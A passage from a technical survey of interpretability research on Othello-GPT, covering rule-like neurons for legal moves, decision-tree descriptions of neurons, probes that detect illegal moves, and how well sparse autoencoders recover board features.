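The rule about A4, B4 and C4 may be one of many that Othello-GPT adds together. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network works out the board with many independent if-then rules rather than a single procedure. Each rule depends on a small part of the board and is usually but not always right. They propose that the network uses these rules, which they call heuristics, both to get from the moves to the board and to get from the board to the legal moves. They say they cannot rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

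The A4 neuron shows that such a rule can be useful without being correct. Othello's rule depends on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, but the neuron responds whenever both squares are occupied. The neuron is still right in most cases, because a disc on A4 must capture something and row 4 is one of only five directions in which it can. Lin and colleagues report that the rule does not generalise to shifted positions on the board.

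They also followed the probe's reading of each square from layer to layer. During the first five blocks, it often rises and falls several times before settling, as it would if later rules were outweighing the mistakes of earlier ones. They applied one probe, trained at layer 7, to every layer, so some of the movement could come from a poor fit in early layers. This effect is probably small, since Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained at different layers point in similar directions. But heuristics aren't the only possible explanation for the movement, since a network that started with rough estimates of the flips and refined them in parallel would also pass through wrong boards before reaching the right one.

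### Neurons that recognise a legal move

The second half of the task is easier to check, because the rules of Othello say exactly what the network has to compute. Let $d$ be one of the eight directions and $s+kd$ the square $k$ steps from $s$ in that direction. With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", a move to $s$ is legal when

$$\text{empty}(s)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{d}\,\bigvee_{k\ge 2}\Big(\text{mine}(s+kd)\;\wedge\bigwedge_{j=1}^{k-1}\text{theirs}(s+jd)\Big).$$

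Each choice of direction and length gives one pattern that makes a move legal. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. The total seems to include 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can make a move legal.

One neuron can recognise more than one pattern. Take D3, which White may play after F4 because D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine". D3 would also be legal if D4 and D5 were both "theirs" and D6 were "mine". Let a square bracket equal 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Then the sum

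$$3\,[\text{D3 empty}] + 3\,[\text{D4 theirs}] + 2\,[\text{D5 mine}] + [\text{D5 theirs}] + [\text{D6 mine}] - 7.5$$

is positive when either pattern is on the board and negative otherwise. This is an idealised example, not a neuron from the network. But a neuron's input is a weighted sum of exactly this kind, and the probes show that the residual stream has a direction for every term.

To find neurons like this, Lin and colleagues counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold. They checked whether it was on exactly when any pattern in a group was present, using only groups whose patterns all make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons did this with an F1 score above 0.99. These neurons are in the second half of the network. Those in blocks 5 to 7 cover 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% if the F1 cutoff is lowered to 0.9 and neurons that serve several moves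 are included. If these percentages are out of 1,036 patterns, coverage of the patterns that can occur is higher, at about 81% and 98%.

These neurons affect the model's predictions. When a position contained one of the patterns of a neuron in blocks 4 to 7, removing that neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 on average and raised the probability of every other square by 0.03. These must be percentage points, since the rises across the other squares roughly add up to the loss. With ten legal moves, each should get about 10%, so no single neuron decides whether a move counts as legal.

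In the eighth block the effect reverses, and removing a pattern neuron raises the probability of its move by 15 points on average, so the neuron was suppressing that move. Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on random play, where every legal move should have the same probability. That would make sense if the effects of earlier neurons add up. A move that captures along three lines may be boosted three times, and something then has to reduce the total before the output.

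Other neurons seem to respond mainly to the move number. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and suggest that they make moves more or less likely according to the stage of the game. A corner, for example, can't be played in the first few moves but is often legal near the end.

### Can local rules add up to an algorithm?

A reader commenting on the post questions the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. When an ordinary program checks for legal moves, the processor carries out a long series of local checks. Without the source code, the only trace of an algorithm is the order of those checks. On parallel hardware even the order disappears, so a correct program looks like a collection of unrelated tests.

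The comment's main example is a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. By hand, one carries digits from right to left. The fast circuit works out every carry at once. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits at place $i$, counted from the right, the carry into that place is

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big).$$

Each term is a local check that doesn't look much like addition. The formula has the same structure as the rule for legal moves, because a carry starts somewhere and passes through an unbroken run of places, as a capture passes through an unbroken line of discs. Circuit theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for every input size. The comment proposes, by analogy, that the heuristics in Othello-GPT amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate all of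 them.

Another commenter doubts that the network could do anything more systematic. If the network finishes computing each board at layer 6, it can't use the finished boards from the first 19 moves to compute the board for the 20th, because all 20 are finished at the same layer. This rules out a separate component that takes the previous board and decides which discs flip. The network has to work from partial results, which can include guesses that are probably right. The commenter also points out that a rule stated in relative terms, such as "one of theirs and then one of mine", would still need a separate check at every square, so it might save nothing over a separate neuron for each place.

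Finding more rule-like neurons cannot show which account is right, since both predict thousands of them. It would help to know how the rules relate to each other. A short description could cover them all if the A4 rule has counterparts on other neurons for A3, A5 and the other edges, but not if each region of the board has its own unrelated rules. The finding that the A4 rule does not generalise favours the second possibility, but it is evidence from only one rule.

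The network's errors could help show whether it uses a correct parallel algorithm, which should fail at random if at all, or a collection of heuristics, which should fail in rare positions that its rules do not cover. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps could explain why the network's top move is occasionally illegal, but they did not examine the failures. They also propose hand-writing a replacement for the network from the rules they discover. Readers suggested training a narrower network on fewer, more varied games, to see whether this would force it to learn something more systematic, or giving a network an image of the board instead of a list of moves.

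The step from board to legal moves looks like a correct algorithm written out square by square, because the patterns for legal moves follow from a one-line formula and the neurons cover most of them. For building the board, the only rule that anyone has traced in detail so far is wrong in some positions and depends on other rules to correct it. The probes of Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions for different squares share parts, but this concerns how the network stores the board, and the rules that fill it in could still be irregular.

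### Decision trees for neurons

Lin and colleagues searched for patterns they had specified in advance. Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a regression decision tree to each neuron. The tree asks yes-or-no questions about the position, at most four in a row, and then predicts the neuron's activation. It can ask whether a square is mine, theirs or empty, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped its disc, which makes 320 possible questions. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and scored them by the share of variation they explain:

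$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation in position $i$, $\hat a_i$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the average activation.

A tree can be rewritten as a logical formula. Every path that ends in a high activation becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the paths are joined by "or". A tree for the idealised D3 neuron would have two such paths:

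- D3 is empty, D4 is theirs, D5 is mine.
- D3 is empty, D4 is theirs, D5 is theirs, D6 is mine.

The second path already uses all four questions. A move that captures three discs in a line involves five squares, so these trees cannot fully describe a neuron that detects such a move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

In the sixth block, trees reach an $R^2$ above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Neurons that trees fit this well are concentrated in the sixth and seventh blocks, where Lin and colleagues also found pattern neurons. Trees did better than linear regression on the same features, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of squares. A neuron can pass the 0.7 cutoff with almost 30% of its variation unexplained, so the trees may miss a good deal of its behaviour.

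Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons in several blocks at a time with the outputs of their trees. They left out the eighth block, whose neurons simple rules do not describe well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in the sixth and seventh blocks. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute to finding legal moves.

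The researchers also ran a finer test of whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons for one pattern and set those neurons to zero. If the trees are right, the move's probability should fall when that pattern makes it legal, and fall much less when only the other pattern, the control, makes it legal.

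| Effect on the move's probability | All squares, pattern | All squares, control | Outer 48 squares, pattern | Outer 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

According to the paper's abstract, the damage was about 5 to 10 times greater for the pattern than for the control. This ratio holds for the two strictest measures on the outer squares. Across all squares, the ratio is three or four for those measures and only about two for the average drop in probability. Results were weakest for the twelve squares around the centre, perhaps because neurons there serve several patterns at once.

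The neurons matter more for their own pattern, but they do not fully explain how the model predicts legal moves. With every neuron that the trees had found switched off, the move still kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, even on the outer squares. Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis misses other mechanisms.

They did not rely on whether the network still ranks legal moves first, because that barely changes when the neurons are switched off. In one example, switching them off lowered the score of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, making the move about 90 times less likely relative to the other legal moves. But illegal moves scored only about 2.2, so D1 still counted as a correct prediction.

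A good tree also describes only when a neuron fires, and neurons with similar triggers can have different effects. Of the four neurons that best signal that G2 has just flipped, two write "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, and the other two do something else related to G2. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes a theory of how the MLPs compute flips, disproves it, and suggests that the failure may be mild evidence against what Lin and colleagues say about individual neurons.

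### Legal moves before the full board

If the network first works out the board and then reads the legal moves from it, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer, for each position, at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the unembedding to every layer, as though the network ended there, and found the first layer at which the $N$ highest-scoring moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones.

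From about move 30, the legal moves often came before the fully correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Requiring every square to be right is strict, because a probe that is 99% accurate on each square, with independent errors, would get the whole board right only 53% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison requiring only 90% of the board to be right, and then only the squares that make each legal move playable. The trend remained in both cases.

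Part of the explanation may be that legal moves are easier to guess late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine emptiness with simple features, such as whether a square is on the border or surrounded by "mine" squares. Such shortcuts would fit the heuristics account well, and clock neurons could in principle control when the network uses them.

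Yet the network still responds to edits of the board at this stage. In 1,000 positions after move 30, adding the probe directions gave an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 for the null intervention. This 94% reduction is almost as large as in the main test. Nanda and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile the results. The network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, one of which uses the board throughout the game. Or it may make a rough prediction with simple circuits in early layers and correct it with the board later.

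The second idea fits the way predictions improve in general. When the unembedding is applied early, the top move is illegal this often:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After one block, nearly four out of five top moves are already legal. Lin and colleagues saw the same gradual improvement in individual games. They also found that illegal moves to empty squares next to a disc score higher than other illegal moves, as if the network first applied the necessary condition of touching an occupied square. They see no sharp boundary between building the board and choosing moves.

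The successful edits rule out a late-game method that ignores the contents of the squares, such as one based only on the move number and the list of empty squares. They do not show that the network uses a complete board late in the game. A shortcut that checks whether a square is surrounded by "mine" would probably use the same directions as the full rule, so an edit would change its output too.

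The probes also become less accurate late in the game, and Nanda and colleagues cannot tell which way the causation runs. The network may compute the board less accurately because it has shortcuts, or it may have learned shortcuts because the board is hard to compute. Fine-tuning experiments described later support the view that it tracks mainly the squares that affect legality. Labels reversed by forfeited turns could explain some of the positions in which the probes never seem to read the correct board. They are a poor explanation for the cases in which the correct moves appear before the correct board, because in those cases the probes eventually read the board correctly.

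### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues asked how often the network makes illegal moves when it plays whole games, and whether these moves can be detected from its activations. They divide illegal moves into three classes: moves to occupied squares, moves that flank nothing, and moves legal only for the opponent. The third class is a special case of the second, but they treat it separately.

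They let the network play 1,000 games against itself, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. It made no illegal move in 885 of them. The paper also plots the probability of an illegal move, which rises to 7.1% at move 58. The caption presents this as the probability for the next move, but according to the appendix it is cumulative. If $p_i$ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal squares at move $i$, the plotted value is

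$$1-\prod_{i\le t}(1-p_i),$$

the chance of at least one violation by move $t$. The risk at any single move is far lower. If 11.5% of games contain a violation somewhere in 58 moves, the average risk is about 0.2% per move. That is higher than the 0.01% in the original study because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move, while the earlier figure counts only the network's first choice.

The internal board also follows the flanking rule closely. Cao and colleagues compared each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc differed by 13.98 on average between the two moves, enough to turn near-certainty about one owner into near-certainty about the other.

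To look for signs of a violation, the researchers replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and recorded the residual stream at that move, after layer 6. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares.

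The directions for the three kinds of violation have negative cosine similarity with each other. Cao and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting the average of the four class vectors from that class's vector, which makes the four results sum to zero before rescaling and so pushes their similarities below zero. They say the negative values make sense because a move cannot fall into two classes at once, but the accuracy figures are better evidence that the activations separate the classes.

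The second method needs no examples of illegal moves. Let $z_t$ be the residual stream at move $t$. The step length is the distance that it travels between consecutive moves:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert_2 .$$

Steps vary with the stage of the game, so Cao and colleagues compared each one with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for legal games at the same move number. They reversed the sign, so that an unusually short step scores high:

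$$g_t = -\frac{d_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The detector averages $g$ over the four steps beginning with the suspect move $t$, subtracts the average over the four steps before it, and multiplies the difference by a constant. A high result suggests that something went wrong at move $t$.

The AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves overall, about 0.76 for failures to flank and about 0.60 for occupied squares. The overall figure rose to about 0.75, for the best of eight types, when the researchers measured steps in the activations of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream as a sum of learned features. Since they picked that type using the same 500 games, the true gain may be slightly smaller. When they compared two legal moves in these activations, the AUROC stayed between 0.485 and 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

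Legal and illegal moves overlap heavily on this measure. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues consider best, the detector catches 66% of violations but also flags 37% of legal moves in the 500-game test. It also needs the three moves that follow a move to score it. In the test, these later moves came unchanged from the original game and might no longer have been legal after the substitution. The same applied to the legal controls, so the comparison is fair, but the score does not measure the network's response to a single move alone.

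Othello-GPT never saw an illegal move in training, so it had no reason to learn to flag one. A simpler explanation is that both detectors respond to the number of flipped discs, which is at least one for every legal move. The network represents flipped discs along fixed directions, so a weighted sum of the activations along those directions can estimate the number of flips, and a linear probe could use a low total as a sign of an illegal move. Fewer flips should also change the activations less, which would explain the shorter steps.

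Local rules might also explain why occupied squares are the hardest case. The A4 neuron's rule requires B4 and C4 to be full, but doesn't require A4 to have been free. An occupied square usually has other discs around it, so a second "move" there could trigger many such rules and produce changes that look like real captures, while an illegal move far from any disc would trigger few.

Nobody has tested these explanations. Cao and colleagues show only that short steps correlate with violations, and they leave to future work the question of whether pushing the activations toward a violation would make the network play an illegal move.

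## Looking for board features without labels

All the probes described so far needed labels, and linear ones worked well only once Nanda had guessed the right labels. Nobody has a list of the right labels for an ordinary language model. Sparse autoencoders try to avoid the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

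In models trained on text, it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the features that matter, because nobody knows the full set. Othello-GPT became a test bed because Nanda and colleagues had already used linear probes to identify a set of its features. For every square, the network has directions that represent statements such as "C3 is mine". A method for finding a network's features should find these, and researchers can count how many it does.

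### How an autoencoder splits up a vector

An autoencoder with $m$ features approximates the residual stream $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i + b.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and $b$ is a constant vector. The activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. It is never negative and usually zero. In the standard design, a matrix and a ReLU compute all the activations in one step. Training then lowers the loss

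$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x),$$

averaged over many positions. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every feature in use, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Nothing in the loss refers to Othello.

To test whether a feature matches "C3 is mine", researchers can count the feature as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, then compare this with the true board. Suppose C3 is mine in 300 of 1,000 positions, and the feature is on in 200 positions, including 190 of those 300. Its precision is 95% and its recall 63%, so its F1 score is 0.76. Researchers who require only high precision would count this as finding "C3 is mine", but those who want a reliable detector would not, because the feature misses 110 of the 300 positions.

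### Nine features out of 180

A 2024 research report that Cao and colleagues cite gave a discouraging early count. It used a new copy of Othello-GPT, trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5% of the model's predicted moves were illegal, and linear probes got 10% of squares wrong. The probes still had an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 square-label pairs, all except the 12 for the four centre squares. Those 180 pairs became the targets for an autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on a late layer of the same network.

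Only nine features had an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine detected empty squares, which are easy to detect. The best feature for detecting which player owned a disc scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip. The best one away from the corners scored 0.83. Repeating the training with ten random seeds produced features for much the same squares, mostly near the centre and the corners.

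The count rose to 33 after readers suggested using earlier layers and separate weights for the two halves of the autoencoder. Readers also suspected that the autoencoder had trained too briefly. It had seen about 5 million positions, four times each, whereas later autoencoders trained on 300 million. The weak copy of Othello-GPT is probably not the main cause of the low count, because another team reported very similar results with the original synthetic model.

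Some of the other features were easy to understand even though they didn't match any single square. One fired most strongly when F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6 were all white, and more weakly when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 was white. Bloom, commenting on the report, said such features are to be expected because the sparsity penalty favours features that combine several facts. An autoencoder may therefore learn "A and B" and "A without B" even if the network stores A on its own.

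To see why, suppose the stream contains one direction of length 1 for each of $n$ discs in a line, all perpendicular to each other. An autoencoder with a feature for each disc has a penalty of $n$. The sum of the $n$ directions is a vector of length $\sqrt{n}$, so a single feature in that direction can reconstruct it with a penalty of only $\sqrt{n}$. For five discs, this reduces the penalty from 5 to about 2.24. Combined features take up more of the dictionary, because other arrangements of the five squares need their own features. They are therefore most useful for arrangements that occur often, as lines of one colour do in Othello.

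Bloom drew a testable prediction from this: combinations of features should classify the board well even where single features do not.

### Tracing a flip through the features

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from 2024, reached a much more favourable conclusion with a smaller network. The network had six layers, a residual stream of 128 numbers and about 1.2 million parameters, and its top move was legal 99.5% of the time. The researchers trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, to see what each one adds to the residual stream.

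The researchers interpreted each feature by plotting what the 2,048 positions where it was most active, out of 1.2 million, had in common. Early layers had features for the latest move, some of which also specified which disc it flipped. Features for the owner of a disc appeared in the middle layers. The last attention layer had many features for empty squares, and the last MLP had many for legal moves. The researchers concluded that dictionary learning had found every type of feature known from probes. This is compatible with the result of 9 out of 180, because they did not count how many squares had a feature of each type.

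They used the features mainly to trace computations. In one game, White played B4 on the eighth move of the game and captured a black disc on C3 against a white disc on D2. (These are the paper's own labels, which number the columns from 0.) A feature of the second MLP already marked C3 as mine at that move. To find out why it was active, the researchers had to divide the credit among the MLP's inputs, which is awkward because an MLP is not linear. The activation function of each neuron can be written as $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma(z)$ acts as a gate. Holding every gate at its value in this game makes the rest linear. An input feature with activation $c_k$ and direction $d_k$ then contributes

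$$w^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\left[\left(W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k\right)\odot \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,x\right)\right],$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's weights, $w$ holds the dictionary's weights for the feature under study, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The three largest contributions came from features of the first attention layer, one for each of the last three moves: White on D2, Black on C3 and White on B4. Two attention heads supplied information about who owned the discs. The second MLP then acted as an "and" gate, detecting a "theirs" disc between two "mine" discs.

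The three inputs record who placed each disc, so the circuit would presumably give the wrong result if one of the discs had since been flipped to the other color. Like the neuron for A4, it seems to produce a rough estimate that later blocks can correct.

The researchers checked their method on 180 active features by removing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the MLP. The method's list of the five most important inputs and the list found by removal had about four inputs in common (the average overlap was 0.68, measured as shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list). Because the method holds the gates fixed, it misses some causes, such as an input that works by switching off a neuron that would have suppressed the feature. The flip circuit comes from a single game, and the researchers don't claim to explain the network in general.

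The dictionaries were not very good either, as the researchers acknowledge. About 75% of the features almost never fired, leaving roughly 256 working features in each dictionary. In the late MLPs, nearly 128 of these, about half, were sometimes active at once, so the description was hardly sparse. The researchers suspect they set the sparsity penalty too low.

### Scoring single squares and whole boards

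*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used more systematic scoring. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on layer 6 of the original synthetic model, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. They used only positions with White to move, and scored 128 properties, "mine" and "theirs" for each of the 64 squares.

Their coverage score asks whether each property has a feature of its own. If $G$ is the set of properties,

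$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(f_i, g),$$

so every property gets the F1 score of its best feature, and the score is the average.

Board reconstruction measures how well the features together predict the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to label each feature with every board property it predicts with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any feature with that label was on, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

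| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, synthetic model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, synthetic model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low reconstruction score for random weights shows that the features reflect something the synthetic model learned. The gap between 0.52 and 0.95 arises because many features respond to arrangements of several squares, as Bloom had predicted. Suppose ten features each fire in a different tenth of the positions where C3 is mine, and never otherwise. Each has a recall of 10% and an F1 score of 0.18, but together they identify every such position without error.

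The published coverage of 0.52 may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the scoring suite, point out that it divides by 192 properties but scores only 128, omitting the 64 for empty squares, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 exceeds the cap, so it must come from a different calculation.

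The score for random weights suggests that the cap applies to the autoencoders. An always-on feature has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of positions in which the property holds, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. The average square is mine in about 26% of positions and theirs in about 26%, so an always-on feature for either property would score roughly 0.42. Two thirds of that is 0.28, close to the reported 0.27.

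The best board reconstruction score, 0.95, is still below the linear probe's, and the researchers conclude that autoencoders miss some of what the network represents. Their coverage and board reconstruction scores both favoured a dictionary of 8,192 features, while the usual measures gave similar results for the two dictionary sizes. Those measures count the active features and test how well the network still predicts moves when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations.

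The paper's new training method is relevant to Bloom's explanation. The ordinary penalty makes activations too small, and for Othello the reconstructions were only about 0.8 of the right size. The new method replaces the penalty with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that a strong activation is penalised little more than a weak one. This should favour combined features even more. In the example of five discs in a line, the penalty at $p = 0.2$ is still 5 for separate features but only about 1.17 for the combined feature. Coverage nevertheless improved. The penalty's preference for combined features is therefore probably not the only reason that single-square features are missing, unless the features had already settled before $p$ began to fall.

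### Do autoencoders reveal more than probes?

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, argue that autoencoders give more robust and better separated insights than linear probes, which they say mainly pick up whatever helps classification. They trained their own eight-layer network on random games and fitted autoencoders to the residual stream after every block. They don't state the dictionary size, but their feature numbers run up to 1,016, which suggests a size of 1,024.

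For the contents of squares, Du and colleagues took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 from each of ten random seeds and counted how often each square appeared. Corners and edges stood out at layer 1, and central squares became more prominent at layers 2 and 4. They suggest that the network learns the shape of the board first and then the squares that flip most often. To compare these features with probes, they counted for each square the MLP neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction. These counts were more scattered over the board.

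One of the two maps shows features of the whole residual stream, and the other shows which individual neurons align with a probe, so the contrast between them is weak evidence about the methods. The probes themselves became more accurate with depth.

An AUROC of 0.7 is also easy to reach. Suppose a square is equally likely to fill at any time $s$ between 0 (the start) and 1 (the end), and a feature tracks only the time $t$. Among positions where the square is full, $t$ has density $2t$, and among those where it is empty, $2(1-t)$. The feature's AUROC for "full" is then

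$$\int_0^1 2t\left(\int_0^t 2(1-s)\,ds\right)dt = \frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83.$$

A feature that only counts moves could therefore pass the cutoff for nearly every square.

Du and colleagues also looked for stability, meaning that a disc can no longer flip. They found the most features with an AUROC above 0.8 at layers 2 to 4. One feature at layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner, and 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares along the edge.

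This feature may only detect whether the corner is occupied. The study labels every corner disc as stable, and an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable one, so stability along an edge starts from a corner. If so, the feature should predict stability less well farther from the corner, as it does. As Du and colleagues describe it, the labelling rule also ignores colour. If A1 is black and B1 is white, the rule counts B1 as stable, but Black can capture it by playing C1. They concede that results varied between seeds and that their stability features may be combinations of simpler edge and corner features.

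The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label. The stability features don't demonstrate this, because the researchers used stability labels to identify them. The natural comparison would have been a linear probe trained on the same labels, but the researchers report probes only for empty squares and each player's discs.

### Why the scores disagree

| Study | Network | Features | What counts as a match | Result |
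|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 research report | New copy, 5% illegal moves | 1,024 | AUROC above 0.9 | 9 of 180, later 33 |
| *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* | New, six layers | 1,024 per attention layer or MLP | Inspection of the most active positions | Every type, no count |
| *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* | Original synthetic model | 4,096 or 8,192 | Best F1 score, or 95% precision | Coverage 0.52, reconstruction 0.95 |
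| Du and colleagues | New copy, eight layers | Probably 1,024 | AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8 | Features for squares and "stability" |

The matching criterion seems to matter most. The same collection of autoencoders looks mediocre when every square needs its own feature and very good when features may be combined. Dictionary size also has some effect, as the comparison of 4,096 and 8,192 features shows. The effect of the choice of network is harder to judge because no study varied only the network.

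Single squares may also be the wrong units to look for, at least in later layers. The neurons that recognise legal moves respond to patterns of several squares, and one reader of the 2024 report found more single-square features in the middle layers and more combinations later on. If so, an autoencoder could describe the network correctly without having a feature for "C3 is mine". But adding the probe's direction for a single square changes the predicted moves as it should, so the network does respond to those directions. The sparsity penalty also rewards combinations, so finding them is weak evidence about the network's own units. The tensor product probes suggest that the directions for different squares share parts, which is a further difficulty for an autoencoder because it learns each feature as a separate vector.

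The most recent scores come from Cao and colleagues, who compared eight types of autoencoder with 8,192 features at layer 6. At default settings, the number of active features ranged from about 33 to 1,808, so the researchers chose one autoencoder of each type with close to 219, or more than three per board square. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the design strongly affects the score even at similar sparsity. Five of the eight autoencoders came from the collection trained in 2024.

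None of the eight beats the 0.95 from 2024, although Cao and colleagues chose them for similar sparsity rather than for the highest score, and averaged over positions differently. Among the studies described here, the best board reconstruction score without labels in training is still 0.95, against 0.99 for a linear probe. The gap in coverage is much wider, whether the best autoencoder's score is 0.52 or 0.78.

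## Random games and championship games as training data

Nearly all the results so far come from the synthetic model. The championship model has the same architecture, but its internal board is much less accurate. This may be because human players choose moves to win, but the two training sets also differ greatly in size and in the positions they contain, so the cause is hard to identify.

### The two sets of games

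Li and colleagues collected human games from two websites, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other. They pooled the games and used four fifths of them, about 112,000, for training. The synthetic model was trained on 20 million games, about 178 times as many.

For human games, the best possible prediction gives each move the probability that a player would choose it, rather than giving every legal move an equal probability. A legal but terrible move gets a probability close to zero. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a study of chess motivated partly by the Othello results, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out that training on strong play therefore does little to teach a network to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

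### Legality and probe accuracy

The table compares the models on the measures from the original study. All figures are percentages.

| | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal | 93.29 | 5.17 | 0.01 |
| Lowest error, nonlinear colour probe | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Lowest error, linear colour probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |

An error of 9.4% is about six squares per board, compared with one for the synthetic model. After the first block, the two models have similar nonlinear probe errors, 12.8% for the championship model and 11.3% for the synthetic one. The synthetic model's error then keeps falling until layer 7, but the championship model's stops falling at layer 4 and rises to 12.4% by layer 8. Perhaps the championship model never learned the corrections that the later blocks make in the synthetic model, or it starts computing its next move earlier and overwrites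 its representation of the board.

Linear probes for black and white do badly on both models, as expected if both networks represent discs as mine and theirs. This is less certain for the championship model, because Nanda and colleagues trained their successful mine/theirs probes on the synthetic model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, writes that the same techniques gave poor results on a model trained on human games, but gives no figures. A very accurate mine/theirs code would be surprising in the championship model, because a nonlinear probe can convert such a code into colours and still got 9.4% of squares wrong.

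### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues used their board edits to find out which squares a predicted move depends on. The procedure is:

1. Record the probability $p_0$ that the network gives to the move.
2. Edit the represented contents of one square $s$, from layer 4 onward, and let the network finish.
3. Record the new probability $p_s$ of the same move, and compute the saliency $S_s = p_0 - p_s$.
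4. Undo the edit and repeat for the next square.

A high value means that changing the square makes the move less likely. The researchers subtract the board's average from each square's value and colour the square by the result. They call the picture a latent saliency map because they edit the network's activations rather than its input.

After F4 and F3, for example, Black has four legal moves, and a perfect synthetic model gives E3 a probability of 0.25. E3 captures the white disc on E4 against the black disc on E5. Before subtracting the average, such a model would have these saliencies for E3:

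| Edit | Black's legal moves afterwards | Probability of E3 | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 to black | C5, C6, D6, F2, G2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E5 to white | D6, F2, F6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D4 to white | C3, C4, C5, E3, F2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| F4 to white | C5, D6, E3, G3, G4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
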